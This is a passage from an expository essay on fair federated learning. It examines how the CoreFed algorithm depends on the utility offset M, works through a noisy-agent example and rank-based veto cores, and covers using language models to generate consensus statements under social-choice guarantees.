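M ≥ (n × w − b)/(n − 1).

The right-hand side equals w + (w − b)/(n − 1), so the threshold approaches the worst loss as the number of agents grows. With losses between 0 and 0.5, the threshold is 1 for two agents, about 0.56 for ten and about 0.505 for a hundred.

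Larger groups keep some protection. If M is 1 and there are ten agents, six who would all have a loss of 0 under the same model can claim a utility of 0.6 each, so they can block a model that gives them 0.5 each. Groups of five or fewer can never block a model.

Chaudhury and colleagues avoid the threshold in theory by setting M less than 0.001% above the worst loss. Utility then measures the improvement over the worst model, and the guarantee is practically the general fair share. This is still a modest guarantee. With ten agents, one whose loss can range from 0 to 0.5 is guaranteed only a loss of about 0.45 or less.

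But cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has no upper limit, because a model can be arbitrarily confident in wrong answers, so the worst loss depends on which terrible models count as possible. In their experiments, Chaudhury and colleagues instead chose M from statistics collected during training, using 1.0 for MNIST and 3.0 for the other two datasets. A model that gives each of the ten digits the same probability has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3, so its utility on MNIST, which is M minus the loss, would be −1.3. CoreFed would then multiply its updates by a negative number and push the model towards higher losses. Zhang and colleagues, who treat M as a setting to be tuned, warn that the logarithm is undefined when the utility is negative and that the updates become extremely large when it is close to zero.

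Some of the CIFAR-10 utilities are also above 3.0, which is impossible with an M of 3.0 because the loss cannot be negative. M must have been at least 3.46 for the larger network. The one clear violation depends on M. If M were 0.44 higher still, the first agent would have a utility of 0.69 under FedAvg and 2.07 under CoreFed, exactly three times as much, and the comparison would no longer show a violation.

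M also affects which model CoreFed selects. Suppose two agents can choose between a model with losses of 0.1 and 0.5 and another with losses of 0.35 each. With M at 0.6, the products of the utilities are 0.05 and 0.0625, so CoreFed selects the second model. With M at 1, the products are 0.45 and 0.4225, so it selects the first. If M is much larger than all the losses, log(M − loss) is close to log M − loss/M, so maximising the sum of the logarithms is nearly the same as minimising the total loss, which is the objective of FedAvg with equal weights.

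### An agent with noisy data

Chaudhury and colleagues argue that the core protects agents with good data from agents with bad data. In their example, which I give here with round numbers, three agents choose between two models:

| | Agent 1's loss | Agent 2's loss | Agent 3's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 334 |
| Model B | 10 | 10 | 900 | about 307 |

Agent 3's data are so noisy that no model predicts them well. Model B has a lower average and maximum loss than model A, so both FedAvg and a rule that minimises the highest loss choose it. But agents 1 and 2 have ten times the loss under B that they have under A, while agent 3's loss is a tenth lower. Chaudhury and colleagues consider A fairer and conclude that agents 1 and 2 would block B.

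Whether the agents can block a model depends on M. Agents 1 and 2 can block B if their M is below 28, because two thirds of (M − 1) then exceeds M − 10. Agent 3 can block A on her own if her M is below 1,050, because a third of (M − 900) then exceeds M − 1,000. If A and B are the only models and each agent's M is just above her worst loss, as recommended in the definition, both models are blocked and the core is empty. If everyone's M is 1,050 or more, both models are in the core. The example works as intended only if M is low for agents 1 and 2 and high for agent 3, for instance because another model would be far worse for her.

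In the experiment with added noise, CoreFed raised the noisiest agent's utility from 1.42 to 1.95 and lowered the other two agents' utilities by 0.02 and 0.03. Because CoreFed divides by utility, it gives more influence to agents with low utility, whether the reason is an unusual population or bad data.

### Ranks instead of utilities

Without convex losses, no positive fraction of each agent's best achievable utility can be guaranteed with a single model. Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* with two agents and a model that has one parameter between 0 and 1. The first agent's utility is 1 when the parameter is 0, falls smoothly to 0 at a point such as 0.1, and stays at 0. The second agent's utility is the mirror image, so every model gives at least one agent zero utility. Using each agent's favourite model for half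 of the predictions would give both an average utility of 1/2, but that requires two models.

One solution is to replace utilities with ranks. An agent's rank for a model is the fraction of all possible models that she likes no better, so it doesn't depend on M. Under the proportional veto core, which Moulin introduced for elections in 1981, a group with 60% of the agents can block a model if there is a set containing more than 40% of all models, each of which every member prefers to the blocked one.

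Such a model exists even for neural networks. Each agent in turn strikes out slightly less than 1/n of all the models, choosing the remaining ones she likes least. Some models survive, and every survivor is in the veto core. Suppose three of ten agents preferred every model in some set to a survivor. None of the three struck out a model in that set, because she would have struck out the survivor first. Together they struck out almost 30% of the models, so the set contains at most slightly more than 70%, which is too small to block.

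The guarantee for a single agent is weak. With ten agents, each is sure to avoid only about the worst tenth of the models, and most settings of a neural network's parameters produce useless predictions. The practical algorithm, Rank-Core-Fed, therefore starts with FedAvg's model, lets each agent sample variations that would benefit her, and applies the vetoes to this small collection. In a CIFAR-10 test with 100 agents, the lowest rank any agent gave Rank-Core-Fed's model was 0.95, compared with 0.88 for FedAvg's and 0.89 for CoreFed's. All three were far above the rank of about 0.01 that the 1/n guarantee requires.

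*Policy Aggregation* (2024) uses the same veto core to choose one policy for people with different goals, where a policy is a rule for how an automated system should act in each situation. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) studies the product rule for systems that learn by trial and error which actions to take on behalf of several agents. It defines the core by each agent's share of the decisions instead of her rewards, so maximising the product of the rewards can give a policy that a single agent blocks.

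### Text written on behalf of many people

Language models can also write a joint statement for people who disagree. Blair and Larson (2025) apply the core to this task in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*. They represent each person by a language model given her opinion. Her utility from a statement is the probability that this model would generate exactly that text. Their method lists the possible statements, finds the lottery over them with the highest Nash welfare, and generates a statement word by word with the probabilities this lottery implies.

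The lottery is in the core, by the usual theorem. In a simulation with 81 possible statements, no group could block it, however polarised the agents were. As polarisation rose, a lottery with equal probabilities became more blockable, and the single statement with the highest total utility became highly blockable.

These utilities have a natural zero, but their scale is questionable. If a person's model gives a word a probability of 1/2, adding that word halves her utility, even if she would hardly notice the word. Four such words would reduce her utility to a sixteenth, below the 1/n guarantee for ten people. Blair and Larson also compared the models' probabilities with the ratings that 42 people gave to statements about abortion. The correlation rose as the models were given more of each person's opinion, but it remained fairly low.

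The number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length, so for longer texts the method considers only some of them. No group can object with one of those statements, but the method may have missed a much better one. If only a single statement can be chosen, there is no core guarantee, and Blair and Larson maximise the lowest utility instead. They recommend using the results to inform discussion, not as binding decisions.

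The veto core can provide a guarantee for a single statement. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) treat the statements an AI system could write as an unlimited supply. Their algorithm samples statements and voters, and with high probability it returns a statement that is approximately in the veto core. They also prove that no algorithm can do this with substantially fewer queries. But the guarantee depends on which statements the system tends to write. If most of them favour one side, the other side can veto the worst ones and may still not get a statement it would accept.
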